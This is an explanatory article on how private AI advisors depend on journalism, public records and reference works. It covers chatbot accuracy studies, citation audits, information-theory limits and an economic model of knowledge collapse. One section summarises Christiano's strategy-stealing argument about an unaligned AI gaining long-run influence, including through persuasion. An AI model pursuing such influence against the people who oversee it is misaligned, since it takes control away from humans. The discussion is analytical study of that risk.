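# The dependence of private AI advisors on public sources of knowledge

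## What a private AI advisor draws on

A private AI advisor is an AI system that finds, filters and interprets information for one person or group and serves that user's interests. A family might use one to choose a school, a pension fund to watch the companies it owns, or a ministry to follow events abroad. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already do much of this work, though each serves millions of customers. The term also covers a stronger, still partly hypothetical case, in which an advisor with a very large budget works for a single client and never puts anyone else's interests first.

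A private AI advisor observes very little directly. Most of what it tells its user began with a person who read an instrument, sat through a trial or wrote down what had happened to them. Its upstream sources are reporting, reference works, scientific and official records, and ordinary human writing. The question is whether the advisor gets worse when those sources do, and whether money or clever engineering can prevent that.

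*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes up the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everybody relies on the testimony of others, from scientists to journalists. A private AI advisor adds a step, since the user relies on the advisor and the advisor relies on the scientists and journalists.

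### The three inputs

An advisor's answers draw on text from training, documents that it looks up, and the user's own data.

A private AI advisor is built around a language model, a program that learns by predicting text. As it trains on very large amounts of text, the model stores a great deal of information about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is broad and instantly available, but it does not include anything that happened after a cutoff date.

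Retrieval supplies information the model lacks. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a database, reads some of the results and writes its answer from them. The filter is the part of this process that selects which documents and claims to keep.

The third input is the user's private data, such as messages, calendars, bank statements and medical test results. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to get much wider access to this data. The advisor can learn about the user's own case from it, but very little about anything else.

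How much retrieval matters depends on the question, and it matters a great deal for recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over fourteen days in February 2026, all written from that day's reports on six regional BBC services. When they turned off web search for the questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy fell from between 89 and 97% to between 51 and 61%. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the models did get something from training, mostly background on people and places already in the news. But even the lower scores overstate what the models learned from training, because a chatbot can eliminate options or guess correctly. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, with search on, average accuracy dropped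 by 16 to 17 points. Turning off search would presumably reduce accuracy far less for a question about how the kidneys work.

### One fact, from the well to the answer

Aldersby, an invented town, gets its water from two wells. A laboratory technician tests a sample from the eastern well and measures nitrate at 74 milligrams per litre, above the legal limit of 50. Her test report is the ground truth in this story, meaning a record made by a person or instrument that observed or tested the fact, which others can use to check later claims. The laboratory sends the report to the town council, whose minutes record the result and a decision to close the well within the month. A reporter at the local weekly reads the minutes, calls the laboratory and writes a story that names the streets on the eastern supply. A volunteer then adds a sentence to the online encyclopedia's article on Aldersby, citing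 the newspaper story.

A week later, a woman who has just moved to the town asks her advisor whether the tap water is safe for her baby's formula. A good reply uses all three inputs. Training provides the general knowledge that nitrate is dangerous to young infants and that boiling the water concentrates it. Retrieval finds the newspaper story. Her private data provides her street and the baby's age. The advisor tells her to use bottled water and not to rely on boiling.

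If the encyclopedia entry is missing, she loses almost nothing, because the search still finds the newspaper story. The entry would matter more in five years if the newspaper's website had gone offline by then.

If the newspaper story is missing, an advisor can still use the minutes, as long as the council puts them online in a form that a search engine can read. An advisor that gets to page 41 of a scanned file can report the measurement and the planned closure, but not which streets are affected, because nobody called to ask. The encyclopedia sentence probably disappears as well. El Louadi (2025) explains in *Can we cite Wikipedia?* that Wikipedia limits itself to non-original knowledge and asks for a reliable published source for every claim, so a volunteer who has only heard about the well can't add it.

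Without the council record, the reporter has at best a technician who is willing to talk. The advisor can tell the mother that a newspaper alleges contamination and that the council has not confirmed it, but it cannot determine whether the allegation is true.

If nobody tested the water for nitrate, other sources have no result to copy, and the advisor's search returns last year's clean result or nothing. The advisor can still tell the user that wells in farming districts sometimes carry too much nitrate and that she could have her tap water tested. That would be excellent advice, though she would have to produce the missing record herself. A worse advisor would take the lack of a bad result as evidence that the water is safe.

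Current systems fail most often in the middle of this chain, where a search has to find a small local fact. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their experiment by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant material, and these failures clustered on very local details, such as incidents in a single village or the business of a local administration. The BBC is prominent and well indexed, so minutes from a small council would probably be harder to find.

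In another 32.7% of the errors, the chatbot found a document on the right topic but with different particulars, and answered faithfully from it. For instance, a BBC Hindi report put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot took its answer from English-language pages that put the figure at 10 to 12%. In Aldersby, the equivalent would be an answer drawn from a story about bacteria in the next town's well that included official advice to boil the water. Boiling makes nitrate contamination worse, but the mother would have no reason to doubt the advice.

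### What AI assistants cite

Several research groups have counted the links that AI assistants attach to their answers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examines 366,087 citations that twelve search-enabled models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave to visitors of a public comparison site between March and May 2025. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines how several systems answered 11,000 past Google queries on eleven topics. These systems include GPT-4o-mini (an older OpenAI model) with web search, and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audits the answers that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave to mental-health questions. The shares below are of all citations, and a dash marks a category outside Yang's main analysis.

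| Study | Questions | News | Encyclopedias and reference works | Government and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, twelve models | users' own | 9.0% | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with search | past Google queries | 7.2% | 27.3% | roughly 7–9% |
| Huang and colleagues, Google AI Overviews | past Google queries | 2.4% | about 10% | roughly 7–9% |
| *Sources of Truth*, three products | mental health, in English | 0.7% | 3.9% | 22.6% |

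The mix of sources, including the share of journalism, varies by subject and by product, even among products from the same company. *Sources of Truth* reports that government and public bodies account for 26.4% of the citations in ChatGPT and 70.6% of those from gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model that the auditors accessed directly through the company's programming interface.

A fourth audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), examined whether people or AI had written the cited pages. It put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 different pages. Wikipedia was the most cited site. It received 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 sites, which together received only 23.8% of all citations, so its overall share was about 3.6%. The other 76.2% of citations were spread across a very large number of sites,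 59.1% of which appeared exactly once.

Allaham and Diakopoulos then used a detector to check for machine-written text in the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract. It classed about 16% of the pages as machine-written, and the share was lowest for ChatGPT (7.3%) and highest for Copilot (27.8%). The true share may be higher, because in a trial on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, the detector classed about three in ten as human-written. An advisor that searches the web today therefore already reads a fair amount of text from systems like itself.

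These counts leave a good deal out, because a link identifies only the page where the system found a claim, and the claim may have started several steps further back. An advisor that cites the encyclopedia for the Aldersby well, for example, adds nothing to the newspaper's count or the laboratory's. All of the questions that Suzgun and colleagues asked came from BBC articles, yet the share of answers that cited the BBC ran from 28.5% for Grok 4 down to 0.2% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which still got 90.4% of the questions right. They conclude that most of the chatbots reached the answer through secondary or derivative sources. Some of those sources will have been other newsrooms with reporters at the scene, so the result doesn't prove that the chatbots depended on the BBC, but it does show that a count of zero doesn't rule this out.

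Citation counts also don't measure how much each page contributed to an answer. When Huang and colleagues compared the answers with the cited pages, Wikipedia accounted for more of the text than its share of the citations would predict, while social media and forums accounted for less, by up to 22 percentage points. Models don't link to what they learned in training, and earlier audits found that many of the links they do give did not support the sentences beside them. The 9% for news could therefore understate or overstate the dependence on reporting, though the example of the well suggests that understatement is more common.

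### Who can use the sources without paying

Much of the argument about these sources relies on two ideas from economics. A public good is something that one person can use without using it up, and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates the first property with a Bruckner symphony, which Sally can enjoy without leaving less for Bob, whereas a bowl of rice feeds only the person who eats it. The economist Richard Musgrave added the second property in 1959. For example, if Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by it.

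Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to its cost. If every household on a street waits for a neighbor to pay for a streetlight, the street may stay dark, even though each would have paid its share to have the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry separates cases where people must contribute something from cases where they must hold back, as with pollution. The sources an AI advisor draws on face both problems when readers never pay for the local paper and publishers fill the web with unchecked machine-generated text.

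Sources differ in how easily their owners can restrict access. Anyone may read Wikipedia and reuse its text under an open licence. Official records are open where the law requires governments to publish them. Scientific journals, as El Louadi notes, sometimes charge readers and sometimes charge authors instead. Access to news varies, and the rules for machines can differ from the rules for people. The BBC uses a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated crawlers should avoid, and has threatened AI companies with legal action for copying its articles without permission. Some AI companies now pay publishers for access. Others, according to press reports that Suzgun and colleagues cite, do not always respect robots.txt files. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites that carried misinformation did, which would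 make the less reliable material easier to get.

A paywall protects an article much better than it protects the facts the article reports. The Aldersby weekly can charge for its story, but it cannot stop the first subscriber from telling the neighbours that the eastern well has too much nitrate. Copyright covers the reporter's wording but not the measurement. The test and the telephone call are the expensive part of the work, yet the facts they establish are harder to sell than the article.

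### The strategy-stealing assumption

One might hope that if everyone had a good advisor, the world would go well without further intervention. A similar idea appears in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers what would happen if humans controlled 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, with goals people do not share, controlled the other 1%. Building on an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with the same share of resources as the AI and the same ability to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole should keep 99%.

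The argument works only if the groups can copy whatever the unaligned AI does. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous strategy to gain about as much. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the profits into its owners' account. The influence has to be flexible, like money rather than a monument to one particular creed, because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

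Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, two of which involve persuasion. In "persuasion as fragility", an AI serves whatever its user wants, so an attacker can change what the user wants instead of defeating the AI. Users could defend themselves by talking to other people only under extremely controlled conditions. Christiano thinks this would work but that many would refuse to do it, because people may be fairly content to keep physically away from danger but would find it much harder to cut off contact with other humans. In "asymmetric persuasion", which he credits to Wei Dai, it may be easier to persuade people of some views than others, such as a simple ideology rather than a subtle set of values. People who hold the easier view can then spread it by persuasion, while those who hold the subtler one cannot do the same. He considers this the more important of the two because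 it matters even before AI is powerful. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on.

A private advisor looks like an easier form of that isolation. It reads outside sources so that its user does not have to, and passes on what is true and useful. If every group can hire an equally good advisor, will each still be able to know what is going on?

Christiano's argument does not settle this, because it is about shares of influence. If nobody tested wells any more and every group's knowledge of the world became less accurate to the same degree, those shares could stay the same while everyone made worse decisions. If the loss of accuracy hurt groups that need to know what others are doing more than groups that profit from confusion, the shares would change too. A group with a bank account and some skill can copy a rival's trades, but it cannot recover missing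 measurements by copying.

Some argue that an advisor's knowledge is limited by its sources, so every group loses when reporting, records and reference works decline. Others reply that a good enough filter can pick out the true claims from unreliable sources, as long as those sources still contain some. Another reply is that anyone who badly needs a fact can pay a reporter or a laboratory to establish it. The most ambitious reply is that machines will make observations and run tests themselves, and will need far less of what people publish.

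## The case that no advisor can know more than its sources

In *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, an essay for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya compares generative AI to a personal butler who brings you exactly what you want. She expects the information it provides to get worse. Establishing facts costs much more than making things up, and readers who get their answers from AI no longer visit the publishers that paid for the reporting. Gorchinskaya predicts that many publishers will collapse as a result, leaving information to be supplied by anyone "who has a stake in persuading you, selling to you, lying to you". She calls their product "factslop", meaning information that looks legitimate but isn't.

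Her example is a newcomer running for local office. A voter wants to know whether anyone has implicated him in corruption, but few people would search through so much noise to find out. A machine could do that search, so this problem looks solvable. The same forecast also implies a worse problem. If the local paper closed before the campaign began, perhaps nobody asked to see the contracts or called the builder who won them, and the butler would have nothing to find.

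Gorchinskaya may be wrong about how many publishers will close. The argument about advisors requires only that an advisor, however skilled and loyal, gets worse if the people who establish facts stop doing so. A theorem from information theory, the mathematical study of communication, makes this precise.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be what the user wants to know, Y everything that reaches the advisor, and Z the advisor's answer. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Suppose that the world affects the answer only through the sources, so that someone who already had Y would learn nothing more about X from Z. Then

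I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The data processing inequality implies that an answer contains no more information about the world than the material the advisor made it from. Yao Xie summarizes the inequality in *Lecture 4* of a university course on information theory: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The proof is short. There are two ways to divide up the information that Y and Z together contain about X, and both must give the same total:

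I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is zero because Z adds nothing for someone who has Y. The second term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y). The two are equal if the answer keeps everything in the sources that bears on the question, and even a short answer can do this. In one of Xie's examples, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses preserves everything that the full list shows about whether the coin is biased.

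If nobody tested the eastern well in Aldersby, Y contains little or no information about the amount of nitrate in it, however many documents the advisor reads.

Xie's lecture also covers Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate based on how much information is missing. If exactly one of 1,024 wells is contaminated and each is equally likely, identifying it takes 10 bits, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. If the sources provide only 4 bits on average, the chance of naming the wrong well is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%. The actual error rate is usually higher. For example, sources that identify the well 40% of the time and are otherwise useless also provide 4 bits on average, but even the best possible advisor using them would be wrong almost 60% of the time. Spending more on the advisor doesn't change these limits unless some of the money goes into new sources.

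### What the theorem leaves open

The inequality is proven, so the dispute is about how much it implies for a real advisor. Y has to include all the information about the world that reaches the advisor, including what its user observes and passes on. If the mother in Aldersby dips a test strip into a glass of tap water and tells the advisor the result, she adds to Y. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that an advisor depends on *public* sources, since a client with her own laboratory could still find out what was in her well if every newspaper in the country closed.

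The limit also applies to all the sources taken together, which can reveal things that none of them contains alone. If one public register lists the owners of companies and another lists the winners of council contracts, an advisor that reads both might discover that the candidate's brother owns the firm that repaved the high street, even if no reporter ever wrote the story. This answers Gorchinskaya's example for some kinds of corruption. It would not uncover a cash bribe, and it requires both registers to exist and to be accurate.

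The argument also overlooks what can be learned by calculation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who sees every consequence of the data at once. For such an observer, a fixed calculation can never add information. But AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became better than any person. Mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms without collecting any data. Finzi and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to say nothing was learned in such cases.

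They demonstrate the effect with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They gave language models random starting rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict the result after 48 steps. One rule produced a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. Another produced results that the models could not distinguish from randomness, and they made no progress. A third produced a mixture of order and disorder, and the models kept improving as they got more computing power. The starting row and the rule completely determined the outcome in all three cases, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have had nothing left to learn, while one with limited computing power had a great deal to learn under the third rule.

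An advisor can know many things that no source states, if they follow from what the sources state. How far this goes depends on the subject. Chess, cellular automata and mathematics have complete rules that are known in advance. With records of fertiliser use, rainfall and soil, an advisor might estimate the nitrate in a well fairly accurately, but somebody has to measure the rainfall, and only a test of the water can show that the estimate is wrong.

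### Missing, false and copied records

The dependence argument covers three different kinds of damage, and an advisor can do different things about each.

When nobody has recorded a fact, an ideal advisor would tell its user that the answer is unknown. Language models often answer anyway. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on questions about obscure subjects, cites earlier research which found that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones and often invent answers as a result. The user then gets a fluent reply about something better documented.

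When records are missing, finding nothing against a person is also weaker evidence that he is honest. Suppose one local candidate in ten takes bribes, and a working local paper would expose eight in ten of those who do. Out of 100 candidates, the paper exposes eight. Of the 92 with no story against them, two are corrupt, or about 2%. After the paper closes, ten of the 100 are corrupt and none has a story against him. If an advisor searches for a candidate's name and finds nothing, the chance that he takes bribes is now 10% instead of 2%. An advisor that doesn't know the paper has closed will greatly underestimate that chance.

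Other records exist but are false. Gorchinskaya describes a 2024 report by Insikt Group, an intelligence firm, on Russian influence networks that used AI to plagiarise outlets such as Al Jazeera and Fox News. The networks added Russian narratives to the copied articles and posted them on many websites, where both people and AI crawlers could read them. An advisor could get the truth from a source that was always wrong by believing the opposite, but a real article with one altered paragraph is much harder to use, because most of it is true and nothing on the page marks the change. To catch the change, the advisor needs the original article or an account from somebody else who was there.

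People usually guard against a false record by comparing several sources, but this fails when the sources are copies of each other. If five sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five copy one original that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right only 80% of the time.

The advantage disappears well before all five sources copy from the same origin. If two of the five share an origin, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If three do, accuracy falls to 80%, because those three always outvote the other two. An advisor that recognised the three copies and counted them as one source would be right about 90% of the time, but it would still have only three independent reports instead of five.

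Copying also makes an advisor overconfident. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, one source that is right 80% of the time makes its answer four times as likely as the alternative. Five equally reliable, independent sources that agree raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but five copies of one source leave them at 4 to 1. An advisor that mistakes the copies for independent reports will treat a one-in-five chance of error as less than one in a thousand. The user sees five links in either case. The problem may grow as machines write more reference material. Marchal and colleagues note that people now use language models to create entire encyclopedias, which can add agreement among sources without adding any observations.

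### Tests of how much the text matters

The theorem sets an upper limit on what an advisor can know, but it takes experiments to show whether real systems do worse on a subject when there is less text about it. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for knowledge that models acquire in training.

The classic study is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear in only a few places. The researchers took trivia questions and real Google queries and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of the trivia questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The count was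 a rough measure, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

To test whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did on the Google queries when they had the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues then ran an experiment that is rare in this field because it requires training a model twice. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. Then they sampled 100 questions at each level of coverage, deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again from scratch.

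The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did only slightly differently on questions that had few, because the first model could hardly answer those either. This is good evidence that training on the documents causes a model to know the answers. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have made it slightly worse at everything, so some of the drop may not be due to the missing documents.

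In the same study, Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text that different groups had assembled separately, and found that they covered much the same facts. When they ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents each collection contained, the rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order. Another crawl of the web therefore adds less than its size suggests. Looking documents up was a much better remedy, and even older models did well on obscure questions when given the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

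Recent models have the same weakness to different degrees. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tests long answers about rivers, natural disasters and cars. A Llama model's accuracy score fell from 0.58 on well-known rivers to 0.25 on obscure ones, and from 0.72 to 0.43 for disasters. GPT-5 scored highest at every level of fame. Few subjects are well known. *LMEnt* (2025) found that 99.7% of the subjects in Wikipedia fall outside the most heavily linked group. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes obscure subjects in its search test because models often haven't stored enough about them.

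An advisor that can search depends less on what it remembers, so the more relevant experiments vary the documents it can look up. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a search index that grew in twelve equal steps from 22 million to 264 million web pages. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. It answered 32.5% of a set of real Google queries exactly right with 22 million pages, 37.0% with 132 million, and 37.7% with all 264 million. The gains came almost entirely from retrieving passages that were more likely to contain the answer, since the models used the passages about equally well at every index size.

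Those figures support the dependence argument, but they also complicate it, because cutting the index from 264 million pages to 132 million would lower this model's score by less than one percentage point. Popular facts appear on so many pages that if half the web disappeared, the other half would still supply most of the answers. The argument depends on pages that have no substitute, such as the minutes of a town council. Removing pages at random and testing the model with questions that many people ask can't measure the loss of those pages. The index may also have overlapped with the models' training text, as Ning and colleagues acknowledge, which would make its size look less important than it is.

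*AskALCF* (2026) comes closer to the case of a single missing record and uses recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The system answers questions from people who use supercomputers. When the researchers added a missing page of documentation, answers to the questions it covered became more complete and more faithful to the sources, while answers to unrelated questions barely changed. Correctness rose too, but the researchers do not attribute that gain to the added page, because the correctness score also moved in a control run.

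The same paper reports the figure that is hardest to reconcile with the dependence argument. Across the wider set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were in the collection, but the search had failed to find them. At most 24% were missing from the documentation itself.

Training data has a similar problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the developers of the Russian assistant Alice, examines web pages that would have helped the model answer factual questions. Adding such pages to the training text improved its scores. Only 35% of the most useful pages, all of which were available online, had made it into the final training collection. The developers had never collected another 41%, and their filters had removed the remaining 24%.

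Models can learn more from the text they already train on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted individual facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and had a model restate them in several forms. Further training on these restatements raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.1% to 29.8% on a test that includes many obscure subjects, although the restatements added no new facts about the world. This also complicates the lesson from Kandpal and colleagues, because part of the apparent shortage of sources is a shortage of repetition, which a developer can supply cheaply once one good source exists.

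Current advisors are therefore well below the limit set by their sources, and for some years better engineering could improve them faster than declining sources made them worse. That would make the decline hard to notice, but the argument would still hold, because each improvement in search and training brings an advisor closer to that limit. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), search systems that match questions to documents by meaning also have more trouble with obscure subjects, so a fact that appears in only one place is both the easiest to lose and the hardest to find.

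### Small languages and places without local news

Averages over popular questions hide the cases where the dependence argument should be strongest. In a language with few speakers, Wikipedia may be a large part of the text a model can learn from. If the argument is right and people fill that Wikipedia with poor machine translations, answers in that language should get worse while answers to the same questions in English stay the same. A fair test would compare answers in both languages before and after people added the translations. It would also have to check whether the answers got worse because the model learned false facts from the translations or because it writes the language badly.

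The natural comparison across places is between towns that lost their newspaper and similar towns that kept it. Researchers would ask an advisor about council decisions, planning disputes and court cases in each town, and check the answers against the original files. The questions would have to come from those files too, because newspaper stories would provide no questions about the towns without a newspaper.

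*The Chronicles of RiDiC* reports no clear geographic bias for rivers, disasters or cars, which counts against the idea that models are generally worse about some parts of the world. It is weak evidence about local news, because rivers appear on maps and in foreign encyclopedias even when the towns beside them have no reporter. The failed searches for village news in the study by Suzgun and colleagues are more relevant, but the BBC had covered every event in that study. The prediction that models give worse answers about a town where nobody covers the council therefore rests on the mechanism and on results from other subjects.

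### Old knowledge in a changing world

The strongest objection is that existing knowledge would outlast the end of new reporting. If every newspaper closed tomorrow, models would still contain what they had learned about kidneys, contract law and the French Revolution, and libraries and archives would still hold the original sources. An advisor could keep finding new connections in this material for decades. Much of what people ask about changes slowly, so users might not notice worse answers to those questions for years.

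The reply is that many facts go out of date, and the data processing inequality shows why. An old test report carries information about the well's current state only through the well's state on the day of the test. Each year adds a step to this chain, and no step can add information. Suppose a well has a one-in-ten chance each year of switching between safe and unsafe. A test result that was certainly correct on the day is still correct 90% of the time after one year, 66% after five and 55% after ten, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. An advisor that ignores the report's date will quote it with the same confidence however old it is.

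Law has the same problem. When the developers of the Alice model assembled legal texts for training, they had to identify and exclude acts no longer in force. A repealed act sounds as authoritative as a valid one, so an advisor can only tell them apart if somebody publishes the repeal and the advisor finds it. A model's memory is a poor substitute for the published text, even when the law is still in force. Given the number of an article in a Russian statute, the base model reproduced the provision correctly in only 6% of cases.

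Some AI companies seem to value old and new information differently too. Gorchinskaya quotes Nick Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who expects AI companies to stop paying for training archives but says, "They will pay for real-time information". Thompson sells current news, so he would benefit if this were true. But if he is right, the companies' behavior fits both the objection and the reply, because they already have the old knowledge and need someone to keep supplying the new.

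How much an advisor loses when reporting stops therefore depends on what its user asks. A student of anatomy could rely on existing knowledge for a long time. The loss would be apparent almost at once to a pension fund that needs to know whether a company's new factory is running, or to a voter who wants to know what the council decided last week. Subjects such as medicine fall in between, since most of the textbook stays valid but a few pages become dangerous to follow. Nobody can tell which pages without new trials and reports of side effects.

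## The case that good private advice runs down public knowledge

Public sources can decline for reasons unrelated to AI, but advisors may also cause some of the decline. Suppose a software engineer spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum. If her advisor instead fixes the bug in a minute, she saves the afternoon and posts nothing. She has acted reasonably, but other engineers and future models have one fewer page to learn from. If this happens often enough, better advisors will run down their own sources faster.

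Financial economics has an older form of this argument. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz considered what would happen if share prices reflected everything that anyone knew. Investors could learn it all from the price, so those who had paid for research would gain nothing from it. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would have no information to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can reveal only part of what informed investors know, because these investors must profit from the rest to cover what they spend on research.

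An advisor that gave every finding to everyone for free would remove the reward in the same way. But the engineer wants her software to work, not to know something that others don't, and she would fix it even if everyone then copied her solution. Her advisor changes what she does for another reason, which three researchers at MIT described in 2026.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes general knowledge from context-specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to many people, who can pool it. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, is about one person's own case. The two are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. The model takes this to an extreme by assuming that context-specific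 knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, as when a doctor has recorded every symptom but doesn't understand the disease.

People acquire general knowledge and knowledge about themselves through the same work. Someone who reads about investing before she chooses a pension learns how bonds behave and how much risk she can stand. She reads to make her own decision, and anything she adds to general knowledge, perhaps by asking a good question in public, is a by-product that mostly benefits other people. Acemoglu and colleagues call this by-product a "thin" public signal and assume that people ignore it when they decide how much effort to put into learning.

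An AI advisor then gives her a recommendation about her own case. This replaces the knowledge she was working to get, so she reads less and the by-product shrinks. A larger stock of general knowledge has the opposite effect, because it makes what she learns about herself more useful.

### The model in equations

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Each person estimates a general fact and a fact about her own case, and an estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. An estimate with precision τ is right with probability

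G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of being right, 2 gives 84% and 4 gives 95%.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge (a different X from the one in the data processing inequality). The precision of what a person knows about her own case is

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I e + τ_A

Here 1/σ² is what she knows at the start, e is her effort, λ_I is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. In the simplest version, output is the minimum of the two inputs, so a decision succeeds only if both estimates are right, which has probability G(X) × G(Y).

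Effort costs e^α/α, where α is greater than 1, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. She stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it gained her:

G(X) λ_I g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The function g is the slope of G, and it gets smaller as Y grows because someone who already knows her own case well gains little from learning more about it. Better AI advice therefore reduces her effort, and so does a smaller public stock X.

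Once everyone has decided, the community pools the by-products, and a new group of people inherits the result:

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G I e) + Σ²

The number of people who share what they learn is I, and λ_G is how much a unit of their effort adds to the stock. The last term, Σ², is the uncertainty that a changing world adds each period, as new diseases appear and markets change. Even perfect knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep contributing just to hold X steady.

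The AI's precision τ_A is constant in these equations. Its advice about the user's own case stays equally good, but the general knowledge she needs to act on that advice runs out. This process differs from the one in which bad sources produce bad answers. A user whose advisor supplied both kinds of knowledge probably could not tell the two processes apart, because she would notice only that its recommendations had stopped working.

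### A worked example

Let 1/σ² = 1, λ_I = 1, Σ² = 0.1, α = 1.2 and λ_G I = 4,000. These numbers are illustrative, not calibrated to any real profession or community.

Without AI, X settles near 4. People get the general fact right 95% of the time and their own case right 68% of the time, so about 65% of decisions succeed.

When an AI with a precision of 1 arrives, it roughly doubles Y, and the success rate rises to about 80%. But it also reduces the return on effort by 57%, and people respond by cutting their effort by more than 98%. The next five groups inherit an X of 2.9, 2.2, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, and they succeed 77, 73, 70, 67 and 64% of the time. The fifth group therefore does slightly worse than people did before AI. The tenth group succeeds 54% of the time and the hundredth about 21%. A period has no specified length in the model, so these figures can't be turned into dates.

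Nobody in this sequence makes a mistake. Once X has fallen to 1.4, a person who gave up her advisor would lower her own success rate from 64% to about 52% without raising X. But if everyone gave up AI at once, X would climb back towards 4. This is the free-rider problem again, except that people hold back effort instead of money.

Less accurate AI does less damage. The table shows where the same example ends up for different levels of AI precision.

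| Precision of AI advice | Success rate when AI arrives | Public stock X in the long run | Success rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 65% | 4.0 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 3.0 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 2.2 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0% |

### When the public stock disappears

A steady state is a level of general knowledge, X, that stays the same from one period to the next. Zero is always a steady state in the basic model. With no general knowledge, learning about one's own case is worthless, so nobody makes an effort or adds to the stock. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome knowledge collapse.

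Whether a small remaining stock of public knowledge recovers or shrinks to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, which in the model is 1/(α − 1). In the example it is 5, so a 1% fall in the return on effort reduces effort by about 5%. If the elasticity is above 4 (α − 1 is below 1/4), a small enough stock shrinks to nothing, which makes the collapse steady state locally stable.

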